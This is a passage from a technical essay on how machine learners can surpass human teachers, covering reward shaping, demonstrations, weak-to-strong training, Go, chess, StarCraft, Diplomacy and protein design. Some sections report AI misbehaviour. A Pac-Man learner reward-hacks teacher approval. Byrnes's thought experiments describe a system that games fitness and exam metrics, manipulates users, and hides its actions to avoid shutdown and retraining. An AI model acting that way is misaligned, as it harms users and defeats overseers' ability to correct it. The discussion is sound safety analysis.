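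The arm stored every advised action with the reward that followed, and learned from those records as it did from its own attempts. A poor correction therefore wasted some time, but the low reward still counted against that action. With a weaker teacher, this is safer than training the learner to copy the corrections. The limit of 100 steps also mattered, because Moreira and colleagues warn that a learner given too much advice never finds out about the alternatives. They also warn that inconsistent advice can be worse than none. On a physical robot, a single bad correction could also break something.

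### Adding human ratings to the reward

The older way to use a rating is to add it to the reward, for example one point for an action the person likes. This can change what the learner learns to do. When Griffith and colleagues tried it, the learner could get stuck in endless loops, a form of reward hacking in which the teacher's approval is the faulty score. Their Pac-Man moved back and forth between two squares until the ghost came near.

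*Potential-based shaping* avoids the problem by having people rate situations instead of actions. If Φ(*s*) is the rating of situation *s*, the learner receives a bonus of γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) when it moves from *s* to *s′*, where γ is its discount factor per step. When the discounted bonuses are added up over a whole game, the ratings in the middle cancel because each is added once and subtracted once. If every finished game has a rating of zero, the total is −Φ(*start*) for every policy, so the best policy stays the best. Griffith and colleagues cite a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell for the condition that a bonus must have this form, and note that infrequent or inconsistent human ratings of actions violate this condition.

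Suppose a Go professional had rated AlphaGo's position at 0.6 before move 37 and 0.4 after it. With no discounting, AlphaGo would have received an immediate penalty of 0.2, then regained it as the professional came to understand the move and raised the rating. A mistaken rating can slow learning, because the learner has to overcome a misleading penalty, but it can't make the best move a bad one in the long run.

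Potential-based shaping is guaranteed not to change which policy scores best, so it is suitable for competence signals but useless for value constraints. If the best-scoring policy does something people find unacceptable, no amount of this shaping will make another policy score higher.

### Copying demonstrations only where they help

Demonstrations are most useful when the learner would rarely succeed by chance. In *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to stack blocks. An arm that moves at random almost never picks up a block, so it gets no reward to learn from. They recorded 100 demonstrations by people using a virtual-reality controller and added a training penalty for differing from the person's action.

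If this penalty applies everywhere, it keeps pulling the learner back to the level of the demonstrations. Nair and colleagues therefore used the learner's *critic*, a second network that estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the reward that will follow from taking action *a* in situation *s*. They applied the penalty only where *Q*(*s*, human's action) > *Q*(*s*, learner's action). As the learner finds better actions, this filter switches off imitation one situation at a time.

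With a reward only for finishing, the arm learned to stack three blocks in 99% of attempts. Imitation alone succeeded in 1%, and reinforcement learning without demonstrations never succeeded. When the arm earned a reward for each block and had no imitation penalty, it learned to add one block and stop, because another attempt might knock over the tower. The human demonstrations made it keep stacking. The filter sped up learning with three blocks but gave mixed results on taller towers.

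The filter can be no more reliable than the critic, which is least accurate at the start of training, when the learner most needs the teacher. *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort* (2023) makes the filter less strict by dropping a demonstration only when the learner's action looks better by some margin. With a margin of 10% and an estimated value of 100 for the learner's action, the filter would keep any demonstration with an estimated value above 90. *SCAPE* (2021) points out that the filter's abrupt switching can also make training oscillate without settling.

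The main alternative is to fade out imitation everywhere. If the penalty's weight shrinks by 1% each round, for instance, about 5% of it remains after 300 rounds. In the robot tasks of *Learning Complicated Manipulation Skills via Deterministic Policy with Limited Demonstrations* (2023), a fading weight did better than the filter in every comparison. The paper suggests this is because the fade is smooth and the critic makes mistakes early on. But *SCAPE* argues that nobody knows in advance how fast to fade, and that the learner still copies the teacher's bad habits while the penalty fades.

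A fade depends only on time, not on the situation. If a learner passes its teacher in most situations but stays behind in a few, the fade discards help it still needs, such as an amateur's advice to KataGo about ring-shaped groups. A filter can keep such advice only if the learner's own value estimates support it. KataGo misjudged those positions, so a filter would have rejected the amateur's move. It seems sensible to use a fade at first, while the critic is poor, then a filter, and to let an outside record of accuracy override the critic where the two conflict.

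### Letting the teacher finish what the learner starts

A teacher can also help by showing where an action leads. *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher* (Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2015) describes a method that does this for tasks made up of many small choices, such as working out the grammar of a sentence word by word. The learner makes its own choices up to some point, and the method then tries every option available there. For each option, either the teacher or the learner makes the remaining choices, with equal probability in the paper's tests, and the method compares the result with the known correct answer. Training then moves the learner towards the options that led to fewer errors.

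An action's value depends on who finishes the task, since an excellent option may be worth little to someone who doesn't know how to follow it up. If a professional who saw no point in move 37 had played out the rest of the game, the stone might never have become useful, and the move would then have looked as bad as the professional thought it was. But a beginner who always finishes alone learns little from the early attempts, since nearly all of them go wrong.

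The table shows the share of words that the trained system attached to the correct parent word. The teachers were programs. The middling one acted well in obvious cases and arbitrarily otherwise, and the bad one always acted arbitrarily.

| Teacher | Teacher always finishes | Either may finish | Learner always finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 90.7% | 90.5% | 86.9% |
| Middling | 87.1% | 90.2% | 86.8% |
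| Bad | 75.8% | 89.4% | 87.5% |

Mixing the teacher's judgement with the learner's own loses almost nothing when the teacher is optimal and gains a great deal when the teacher is bad, so it suits an operator who doesn't know how good the teacher is. Oddly, mixing in a teacher that acts arbitrarily did better than having no teacher, so part of the advantage may have little to do with the teacher's skill.

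Chang and colleagues also prove that, if the underlying training works well, the learner ends up either about as good as the teacher, with little to gain from changing any single choice, or much better than the teacher. They also show that reaching a point where no single change would help can take a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of choices. The method needs a correct answer or some other outcome signal to score finished attempts.

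### Training a strong model on a weaker one's answers

Language models raise the problem in a sharper form, because people may soon have to train models on questions that they often answer wrongly themselves. In 2023 Burns and colleagues set up an experiment to study this, with a small model in place of the human teacher. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, describe its three steps. The experimenters train a small model on correct answers. They then have it answer new questions, and train a large model on those answers, mistakes included. Finally, they train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see what it could have achieved. The result is the share of the gap that the large model closes:

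(student trained by the weak model − weak model) / (student trained on correct answers − weak model).

The large model often outperforms its teacher because it has already learned much of the subject in earlier training, and the teacher's answers mainly show it what the task is. But it also learns some of the teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues tried to limit this by training the model partly on its own answers, regardless of the question.

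Lang and colleagues let the student keep its own answer only where that answer is probably better than the teacher's. They use a separate set of questions with known answers to train the student to predict whether it will answer a question correctly. If the predicted chance is above 80%, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the teacher's answer, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions. The table shows accuracy on three sets of yes-or-no questions. The teacher is GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, and the student is a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family.

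| | Science questions | Reading questions | Commonsense questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher | 64.7% | 64.9% | 67.2% |
| Student, all of the teacher's answers | 77.9% | 65.9% | 72.0% |
| Student, partly its own answers everywhere | 82.2% | 62.2% | 73.4% |
| Student, its own answers where it is confident | 83.3% | 68.6% | 75.1% |
| Student, correct answers | 93.4% | 89.9% | 89.7% |

On the reading questions, a student that relied on its own answers throughout did worse than its teacher. Relying on them selectively avoided this, but closed only 15% of the gap, compared with 65% on science. The models are tiny by current standards, so the pattern is more informative than the exact figures.

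Lang and colleagues kept the 80% threshold when they switched to a better teacher. By the log-odds rule, a student should keep its own answer whenever its chance of being right exceeds the teacher's. The threshold would then be about 65% with GPT-2 and about 80% with the better teacher, which scored between 79% and 84%. The fixed threshold may therefore have made the students rely too much on GPT-2, though training on a set of answers differs somewhat from choosing between them one at a time.

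A student copies some of its teacher's mistakes more than others. Suppose a student can draw only straight lines and learns from a teacher whose curve is wrong. If the teacher's curve wobbles around the right line, the student draws the right line without the wobble. If the curve has the wrong slope, the student copies the slope. The teacher with the wobble can therefore produce a better student than the teacher with the wrong slope, even if its own curve is less accurate.

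Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, turn this into a theorem. They split a teacher's error into a part the student can reproduce and a part it can't. For the simplest kind of student they study, the student's average squared error is what it would be even with correct answers, plus the square of the part it reproduces. In one of their examples, two groups of teachers have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's is 3 with one group and 6 with the other. Weighting teachers by accuracy can be far from the best choice, because it may give almost no weight to a teacher whose large errors the student would not have reproduced.

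The proofs cover students whose predictions depend linearly on the teachers' answers, and all the experiments use artificial data. Nobody has yet shown how much accuracy and value differ when humans teach large language models. The gap could be larger than in experiments with small models as teachers. Common human misconceptions appear many times in a large language model's training data, so the model may reproduce them more easily than GPT-2's errors.

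Li and Cai also prove that an operator cannot determine which teachers to trust by comparing their answers with each other, however many answers there are. They construct two cases with two teachers each. The teachers' answers are identical across the cases, but the best weights are 5/8 and 3/8 in one and 3/8 and 5/8 in the other. Telling the cases apart requires correct answers to some of the questions. The number of correct answers needed grows with the number of teachers but not with the size of the student, so checking a few hundred answers may be enough for a handful of teachers. The operator can then train a trial student on each teacher's answers and see which student or mixture of students does best on the checked questions.

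## Replacing human moves with game results

When a task has an outcome signal that people trust, an operator can train on results alone, without human judgements. Games have the longest record of this because their rules determine who won. DeepMind removed human moves from AlphaGo's training in stages, so comparing successive versions gives some idea of what those moves had contributed.

### Why the weaker network gave better suggestions

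*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues) describes the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan in 2015. Its policy network, trained on 30 million human moves, correctly predicted human moves in new positions 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best network from any other group. The team then copied the network and trained the copy further by self-play, rewarding only wins. The copy won more than 80% of its games against the original when neither looked ahead.

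AlphaGo does look ahead, though, and in the full program the human-trained original worked better than the stronger copy. To see why, it helps to know what the search uses the network for. Before each move, AlphaGo runs many simulations of how the game might continue. At every step of a simulation, it follows the move with the highest total of two numbers. One is the average result of earlier simulations through that move. The other is a bonus for moves it has looked at little so far, which DeepMind's next Go paper writes as

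*c* · *P* · √*N* / (1 + *n*).

Here *P* is the probability the policy network assigns to the move, *N* is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, *n* is the number of those that continued with this move, and *c* is a constant.

So the network affects how soon the search examines a move, but doesn't pick the move. For an untried move, the bonus is *c* · *P* · √*N*. If the network gives a good move a probability of 0.1% instead of 10%, the bonus is a hundred times smaller, and *N* has to be ten thousand times larger to make up for it. All else being equal, a move that the search would have tried after 10 simulations is now tried after about 100,000. The search can still reach unlikely moves, as it did with move 37, but it needs more simulations to do so.

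Self-play that rewards only wins tends to make a network narrow in this way. A network that plays without looking ahead does best by putting all its probability on the move most likely to win, because playing any other move usually lowers its chance of winning. Human moves come from many players with different styles, so a network that predicts them has to spread its probability over several plausible moves. Silver and colleagues suggest this explanation, writing that people select "a diverse beam of promising moves", but they present it as a presumption and report no test of it.

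Suppose one network's first choice is the best move in 60% of positions, but it gives almost no probability to any other move. A second network's first choice is best in only 45% of positions, but its top five choices include the best move in 95%. The first network should win when the two play each other directly. But a search that has time to examine five moves, and a good way to judge the results, will do better with the second. The human moves were no longer useful as signals of competence, but they still helped the search choose which moves to examine.

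Self-play was more useful for estimating who was winning, which AlphaGo did with a second network, the value network. AlphaGo played better when this network learned from the stronger copy's games than when it learned from the human-trained network's games.

Human games also contained too few independent results. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share one winner, so a value network trained on complete human games memorised them. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on games it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. No collection of human games was large enough to train the network on only one position per game, so Silver and colleagues generated 30 million self-play games and took a single position from each. The error was then 0.226 on the training data and 0.234 on new games.

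### Removing the human moves

AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and learned only from games against itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a single network that outputs both a probability *p* for each move and an estimate *v* of who will win. In each position, the search uses the network to run 1,600 simulations, and the share that each move receives becomes a target, π. When the game ends, the winner becomes another target, *z*, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then reduces

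(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*,

plus a small penalty that discourages large weights in the network. The first term makes the network better at predicting the winner. The second makes its move probabilities more like the search's.

The search therefore replaces people as the source of demonstrations. It plays much better than the network it teaches. In the final version, the network alone had an Elo rating of 3,055, and the network with search had 5,185. When the network improves, the search that uses it improves too, so the network doesn't catch up with the search the way it catches up with a human teacher.

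DeepMind also had to replace the variety that human moves had provided. The training targets helped, because π usually gives probability to several moves. In each position of a self-play game, a quarter of the probability that guided the search came from random noise, so every legal move had some chance of being explored. For the first 30 moves, the program picked moves in proportion to their share of simulations instead of always playing the one with the most. A new network began generating the self-play games only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against the current best, which an equally strong network would do by luck about 2% of the time.

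To compare this with human teaching, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design to predict human moves. The table gives both networks' results on professional games. The errors are on a scale where giving both players even chances of winning every time scores 0.25.

| | Trained on human moves | Self-play for three days |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the professional's move | 54.3% | 49.0% |
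| Error in predicting the winner | 0.207 | 0.177 |

The self-play network predicted professionals' moves less accurately than the human-trained network, but it predicted the winners of their games more accurately. It played worse at first but overtook the human-trained network within 24 hours. Because the two networks had the same design, this is good evidence that self-play beats imitation in Go. It doesn't show whether self-play works better with or without initial training on human games.

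The more famous results are harder to interpret. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had played Lee Sedol, but DeepMind had also redesigned the network. In a separate test where every network learned from the same games, two changes to the design added about 600 Elo points each. These changes may explain most of that victory.

AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison. It had the same network design and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, and it beat top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat Master 89–11. Zero's Elo rating was 5,185 and Master's was 4,858, a gap that predicts about 87 wins in 100 for Zero. Master had started from human moves, which fits the paper's warning that human data "may impose a ceiling". But Master also used hand-made descriptions of the position, and it judged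 positions partly by playing them out quickly to the end with a simpler policy. Any of these might have held it back. Isolating the effect of the human moves would require two runs that differed only in whether they started from those moves, and preferably several of each, since a single run may do well by luck.

The human moves did save time, but only a few hours of training by Silver and colleagues' estimate, which is very little when a program can play millions of games against itself. The saving was larger for some ideas than for others. AlphaGo Zero quickly learned most of the basic ideas of Go, but it was slow to learn ladders, which human beginners learn about in their first lessons. Ladders are long sequences of captures that can run across the whole board.

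People still had to define winning. The usual human scoring rules are not well defined if a game stops before the players have settled their boundaries, which happens often when a program plays at random. DeepMind therefore used Tromp-Taylor scoring in training, which a computer can apply to any final board.

### What a hand-written evaluation was still worth

In chess, people had coded their judgement into the programs as a handcrafted evaluation, a set of rules for scoring a position on factors such as the value of the pieces and the safety of the king. The engine's search uses these scores to choose a move. In version 12, Stockfish, the strongest chess engine, introduced a small neural network to score positions and kept the handcrafted evaluation alongside it for five releases.

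In July 2023, Stockfish's developers removed its handcrafted evaluation, which made up about a quarter of the program. Their note, reposted in *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux* (2023), reports three tests of 100,000 games each. The version without the handcrafted evaluation was weaker by 2.35, 1.74 and 1.70 Elo points, with a margin of error of about one point each time. In the first test, it scored 49.7% against the old version. The loss was probably real, but so small that it took a very large number of games to detect.

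The two points measure what the human rules added to an engine that already had the network, not how good the rules were by themselves. The note calls the rules probably the best of their kind. By then Stockfish used them only when one side was so far ahead in material that a fast, rough evaluation was better than a slow, accurate one. The note suggests that a faster and less accurate network might do this instead. The next release, Stockfish 16.1, added a second network for easily decided positions. That release gained up to 27 points over its predecessor, though other changes contributed too.

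People still help design the network's inputs. The release notes for Stockfish 18 describe new "threat inputs", which indicate which pieces are under threat. With these and other improvements, the engine gained up to 46 points over version 17. The network now learns how much a threatened knight should matter, instead of developers deciding it. It learns this from over 100 billion positions scored by Lc0, another chess engine, which learned by self-play.

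### Choosing where self-play begins

A program trained on its own games learns little about positions that never come up in them. People can fill some of those gaps without telling the program what to play.

The clearest example is problem 120 in *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection of Go problems from 1713. Players often call it the hardest ever composed, and people have spent years on it and written books about it. According to Jane Street, the trading firm where KataGo began, no earlier program, including KataGo, had analyzed it correctly. The problem depends on unusual shapes and fights between very large groups, where one early choice can matter a hundred moves later.

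KataGo's developer therefore spent a week training the program on this problem. Some of the self-play games were ordinary ones, to preserve its general skill, but about 70% started from positions in the problem. Of these, a sixth started from the problem's first position. The others started from later positions, most of them probably from human attempts at a solution and some from lines that KataGo preferred. The program received no information about which moves people thought best or who they thought was ahead. Before each game, it adjusted one side's compensation points to make the position look even, so every point could decide the game.

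In the last few days, KataGo rediscovered the "guzumi", a very strange move that human analysts had found. It confirmed most of their other surprising tactics and found what look like mistakes in some side variations. It also suggested three new moves along the main line. The best human solution had Black winning by three points, but KataGo's has White winning by one or two. Early human study seemed to support the new moves, but nobody had proved them correct.

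The human positions may not have been essential. Nobody ran the same training from the first position alone, so it is unclear whether KataGo would have got stuck without them or just taken longer. Still, starting games from these positions was a safe way to use human analysis that was partly wrong. If people had used the moves they believed were best as training targets, KataGo would have learned their errors too. When games started from a mistaken variation, their results could expose the mistake.

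KataGo's *Experimental Neural Nets* used the same idea in general training, with 5% to 10% of the material coming from humans and other outside sources. Some of this material provided starting positions, and some provided "hints", which are unexpected moves that might be good and that KataGo then searches more deeply. A hint is guidance about a single action, but the search and the game's result determine what the program learns from it. Hints can introduce good moves that the program would otherwise have kept missing, at the risk of wasting some computing time on bad ones.

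The developers wanted partly to improve KataGo's play in the flying dagger, the corner opening in which Li had beaten a different program. They warned that the new networks might be slightly weaker against other versions of KataGo, perhaps because they had to learn more kinds of position. They hoped for better results against unfamiliar opponents but had not yet tested this. An operator who measured progress only by self-play could therefore reject a change that made the program more reliable against other opponents.

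### StarCraft: strategies that trial and error misses

In the video game StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. DeepMind's program AlphaStar chooses from about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step and takes thousands of actions in a ten-minute game. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues explain in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* why learning by trial and error is difficult in this game. A program that has learned to fight well with ground units will lose more often if it builds a few aircraft and uses them badly, so training discourages aircraft. It would have to build aircraft and use them skilfully over thousands of steps to discover that they are good, and this is very unlikely to happen by chance.

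AlphaStar used human games in three ways. It began as a network trained to imitate human players. During reinforcement learning, it was penalized whenever its action probabilities differed from that network's. In some games it was also rewarded for following a strategy from a human game, such as the order in which the player constructed buildings. The table shows the program's rating with each addition, on a scale where a program that never acts is rated zero.

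| Use of human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation, with no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from an imitation start | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with the penalty and human strategies | 1,540 |

Without human games, the program rated well below StarCraft's built-in "very easy" opponent, which rated 418. Starting from imitation solved most of that problem, but reinforcement learning then added only 84 points. The penalty added another 380, enough to win about 90% of games against the version without it. Starting from imitation was not enough, probably because the program soon abandoned human strategies that it had not yet learned to use well.

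These were short runs on one map with one pairing of the game's three races. They show how slowly the program learned without human games, but a much longer run might have ended differently.

DeepMind kept AlphaStar's imitation penalty on everywhere, whereas Nair and colleagues switched theirs off where the demonstration looked worse. AlphaStar still improved far beyond the players it imitated. The imitation network ranked above 84% of players on the game's official server, and the final program ranked above 99.8%. The penalty discouraged unusual actions, but the program could still adopt them if they won enough games. The penalty also kept a wide range of human strategies in use long enough for the program to get good at them.

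### Diplomacy: when a good move depends on what people expect

More computing could in principle make up for a lack of human data in Go and StarCraft, but not in some other games, such as Diplomacy. In this board game, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. They write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time, and a player usually needs help from others to make progress. Researchers often study the "no-press" version, in which players can't talk and have to show their intentions through their moves.

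*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes a program called DORA that was trained entirely by self-play. In a two-player version of the game, DORA became better than any human. In the seven-player game, a program that had learned from human games did extremely badly against six copies of DORA, and a single DORA did badly against six programs that had learned from human games. Each way of playing worked only when the other players used it too.

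In a balanced two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play can find a strategy that at least breaks even on average against any opponent. But games with cooperation can have many stable ways to play, and human players may use only a few of them. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that even infinite computing power would not help a program choose the human ones. For example, if programs developed a language by playing with each other, it would almost certainly not be English.

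Their solution keeps human play as an anchor. An imitation network first learns τ, the probability that a person would take each action. The program then looks for a policy π that maximises

expected score − λ × *D*(π, τ),

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far π departs from τ, and λ sets how much that matters. If the other players' behaviour is fixed, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to τ · *e*^(*Q*/λ), where *Q* is the action's expected score.

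The weight λ lets the operator choose any point between copying people and ignoring them. Suppose people choose one action 10,000 times as often as another. The program is equally likely to play either only if the rare action's expected score is higher by λ × ln 10,000. With λ at 0.01, that is about 9 percentage points of score, which is a lot in a game where an even share is 14.3%. With λ at 0.0001, it is less than a tenth of a point.

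The resulting program, Diplodocus, uses different weights to predict the other players and to choose its own actions. Its predictions assume that some players stay close to typical human play and others depart from it to score more. For its own actions, it uses a weight of only 0.0001, except on the first turn, when a higher weight makes its openings look more human. Diplodocus therefore uses human data mostly to predict what the others will do, and remains free to find the best reply.

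Bakhtin and colleagues tested their programs against a mixed group of other programs. They also tested some of their programs in a tournament with 62 people. Each of the 200 tournament games had one program and six people, who did not know which player was the program. Each program in the tournament played 50 games.

| Program | Use of human play | Score among programs | Score among people |
|---|---|---|---|
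| Diplodocus-High | Strong anchor in self-play | 28% | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Looser anchor in self-play | 29% | 26% |
| BRBot | Trained against imitations of people | 18% | 23% |
| DNVI | Starting point only | 15% | Not entered |
| DORA | None | 13% | 13% |

Among the 43 participants with at least five games, Diplodocus-High ranked first by Elo rating and DORA 32nd. The tournament scores are uncertain by three or four points, so they don't prove that Diplodocus was better than the best people, or even clearly better than BRBot, but the gap to DORA is much larger. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which program was which. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

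As in StarCraft, starting from human games achieved little by itself. DNVI began with networks trained on human games, but in games among programs it scored only two points more than DORA. Both moved further from human play as training continued. AlphaGo Zero also predicted human moves less well than a network trained to imitate them, but this didn't matter because it could win without its opponent's cooperation. For DORA, a similar difference meant that its moves no longer worked with those of human players.

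### Does human judgement cap what a learner can do?

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that AI systems in general should follow the path from AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero. They object to what they call human prejudgement, where an expert rates an action without seeing what it leads to. They write that this usually puts "an impenetrable ceiling" on a system, because the system can't discover strategies that the rater undervalues. They want rewards to come from an action's consequences instead. For example, they expect an assistant to learn more from a person's report of how a cake tasted than from an expert's opinion of the recipe.

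The ceiling is probably real, but it is higher than the teacher's own level of play. The limit is what people can recognise as good before they know the result. That includes some moves they would never have thought of, but probably not move 37.

Diplomacy is only a partial counterexample. DORA learned from experience, but only by playing copies of itself. A program that played millions of games with people could learn their conventions from the results, as Silver and Sutton would want. But people can't play that many games, and the tournament had only 200. When a program can't get enough experience with people, records of their past actions are an easily obtained substitute.

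Silver has since started a London company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue the idea, aiming to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six “cofounders”* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest first funding round in Europe so far. In June it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, according to *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026). Three of the six senior people it had added by September had worked on AlphaStar, so they know from experience how much a system can depend on human data when trial and error alone fails.

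The harder problem is what to reward. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning did not move from simulations with precise rewards to real problems with vague ones. They propose that a neural network should work out the reward from measurements, guided by the user. If the user asks to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. If the user wants to learn Spanish, the reward might use exam results. The user also says how satisfied they are, and the system adjusts the mix of measurements to increase that satisfaction. This could let a small amount of human feedback direct a large amount of learning.

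Byrnes (2025), who works on the safety of reinforcement learning, replies in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that a capable system could score well on all of these measures without doing what the user wants. It could strap the step counter to a paint shaker, drug the user to lengthen their sleep, or bribe whoever runs the Spanish exam. Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward gives the system another measure to game, since it could pressure or manipulate the user into reporting that they are happy.

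Byrnes argues that adjusting the mix of measurements doesn't solve this. If a system can give any weight to each of 100 measurements, but every possible combination rewards some dangerous behaviour, then even a clever method for choosing a combination will choose a dangerous one. Silver had said in an interview that a system making too many paperclips would notice people's distress and change course, though he added that the problem needs much more research. Byrnes replies that the system could also reduce the signs of distress by controlling the people who show them.

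Byrnes accepts that developers can fix many such failures today by switching the system off, changing the reward and retraining it, but argues that a system good enough at planning would expect this and try to prevent it, perhaps by hiding what it was doing. The examples are thought experiments about systems far more capable than those of 2025, and Byrnes asserts rather than shows that every combination in a very large set of rewards would be dangerous. But Silver and Sutton don't name a safe combination, and whoever wants to deploy one should have to show that it is safe.

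Go avoids the problem because a computer scores the final board by a fixed rule, and nothing AlphaGo Zero can do on the board changes the rule or the computer. The difficulty of the game has little to do with it. But a fitness assistant acts in the same world as the step counter and the user who rates it, so it can change the score without improving what the score is supposed to measure.

Byrnes agrees with Silver and Sutton that very capable systems will probably need long-term goals and strategies that people don't understand. Farquhar and colleagues want to avoid such strategies, but Byrnes considers their method too restrictive. Still, a person who knows much less about exercise than the assistant could look at its plan and reject the paint shaker.

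## Replacing human judgement with laboratory measurement in protein and RNA work

Biologists can test many of an AI system's proposals in the laboratory. If a program designs a protein to stick to another protein, an instrument can measure whether it does, whatever experts thought of the design. Measurement shows whether the design worked, much as the rules of Go determine who won, but it is slower, costs money and is sometimes wrong.

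### AlphaFold and experimental structures

The best-known AI system in this field, DeepMind's AlphaFold, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. It learned from structures that experimenters had already worked out, not from people approving or rejecting its actions. The experimenters worked out these structures by interpreting measurements, so some contain mistakes.

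A model can still be more accurate than some of the measurements it learns from, because independent errors average out, as a teacher's random mistakes do. If 100 experiments each locate a similar atom with an independent error of 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre), a model that learns their common pattern will be off by about 0.1 ångström. Averaging does not reduce an error that all 100 experiments share.

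Physical regularities also help, because a model can learn where hydrogen bonds form from clear structures and apply this to proteins with poor data. DeepMind trained AlphaFold2, the 2020 version, partly on its own output. An early copy predicted structures for about 350,000 sequences, and the final version trained on the confident predictions alongside the experimental structures. As with the language models trained on their own confident answers, this works only if the confident predictions are usually correct.

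*The accuracy of protein structures in solution determined by AlphaFold and NMR* (Fowler and Williamson, 2022) compares AlphaFold2's structures with those from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which studies proteins in solution. AlphaFold was trained mostly on crystal structures, as the review *AlphaFold two years on* notes, so the study compared it with a different experimental method more than with its own training labels. Fowler and Williamson used the NMR signals to estimate how rigid each part of a protein is, then checked which structure matched those estimates better, so they did not have to assume that either structure was correct.

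Across 904 human proteins, AlphaFold's models scored an average of 28 points higher than NMR structures on a scale from 0 to 200. They were better by at least 50 points for 273 proteins and worse by at least 50 for only 22. AlphaFold did better mainly because it correctly placed hydrogen bonds that the NMR structures lacked. However, an NMR result is a set of alternative models, and AlphaFold scored only 2 points higher than the best model in each set. *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures* found that for small, fairly rigid proteins, AlphaFold's models fitted the NMR data at least as well as structures that experts had built from those data.

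At CASP14, the 2020 structure-prediction contest, the official answer for one protein, T1029, was wrong. No entry scored above 45 out of 100 on it, whereas AlphaFold2's median score across the contest was 92. The organisers had graded the entries against an NMR structure, and researchers later found that the list of signals used to calculate it omitted many that were visible in the data. They corrected the list and recalculated the structure, using AlphaFold's predictions as a guide. The new structure closely resembled AlphaFold's.

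Experiments are still more accurate than AlphaFold in some places, often where a protein moves a lot. In one of the 22 cases, AlphaFold predicted an unbroken helix where the NMR data showed a break. Fowler and Williamson suspect that broken helices are rare in crystal structures, which would make this the kind of shared error that averaging can't remove. AlphaFold's confidence was low there, but Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, found that even some very confident predictions disagreed with crystallographic data, for example in how the parts of a protein were arranged. They conclude that predictions speed up experiments but do not replace them.

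Laboratories have begun to use AlphaFold to make new labels. *Protocol for deriving distance restraints from AlphaFold* explains how to use AlphaFold's high-confidence predictions to interpret NMR signals. This saves work, but a structure produced this way is a weaker check on AlphaFold because it may share AlphaFold's mistakes.

### Players' moves in Foldit and Eterna

In two online games, people did guide single actions. In the interview *Protein designer David Baker*, Baker recalls that volunteers used to lend their home computers to a protein-folding program, which showed its progress as a screen saver. Some wrote in to say they could fold the proteins better themselves. This led to Foldit, in which players move the parts of a protein model and the game scores the result.

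The 2016 paper *Determining crystal structures through crowdsourcing and coursework* reports that Foldit players built models from crystal data at least as well as trained crystallographers and the best automated methods. It attributes part of their success to the game's scoring, which accounts for more physical forces than the crystallographers' software did, so the result measures the players and their tools together.

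The players also relied on automation. *Building de novo cryo-electron microscopy structures collaboratively with citizen scientists* describes four puzzles based on electron-microscope data. The winners generally folded the protein by hand first and later ran small programs that players had written. Their moves probably helped most by choosing where to search, as the human-trained network did in AlphaGo. Players can probably add little to AlphaFold's predictions of a shape from a sequence alone, but they can still help fit a model to experimental data. *Reconstructing biological molecules with help from video gamers* reported in 2025 that they were still improving experimental structures.

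Eterna is a similar game for RNA, a chain of four kinds of nucleotide that folds back on itself. Players choose a sequence of nucleotides to make the chain fold into a target shape. In the early rounds, according to The Scientist's *Gamers Solve RNA Structures*, players voted each week for eight designs, which researchers made and tested to see how they folded. The players then used the results to write design rules. Their votes decided only what to test, so a popular but mistaken idea used up a few experiments before the measurements showed that it had failed.

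In *EternaBrain* (2019), Koodli, Keep and colleagues instead trained a neural network directly on 30,477 moves by 72 top players. It predicted the player's choice of nucleotide 51% of the time and its location 34% of the time. Combined with six strategies that players had worked out, it solved 61 of the 100 puzzles in a standard benchmark. *Eterna is Solved* (2025) presents a search algorithm that solves the whole benchmark. A search can check enormous numbers of sequences quickly because a folding program determines whether a design is correct in these puzzles, though real RNA may fold differently.

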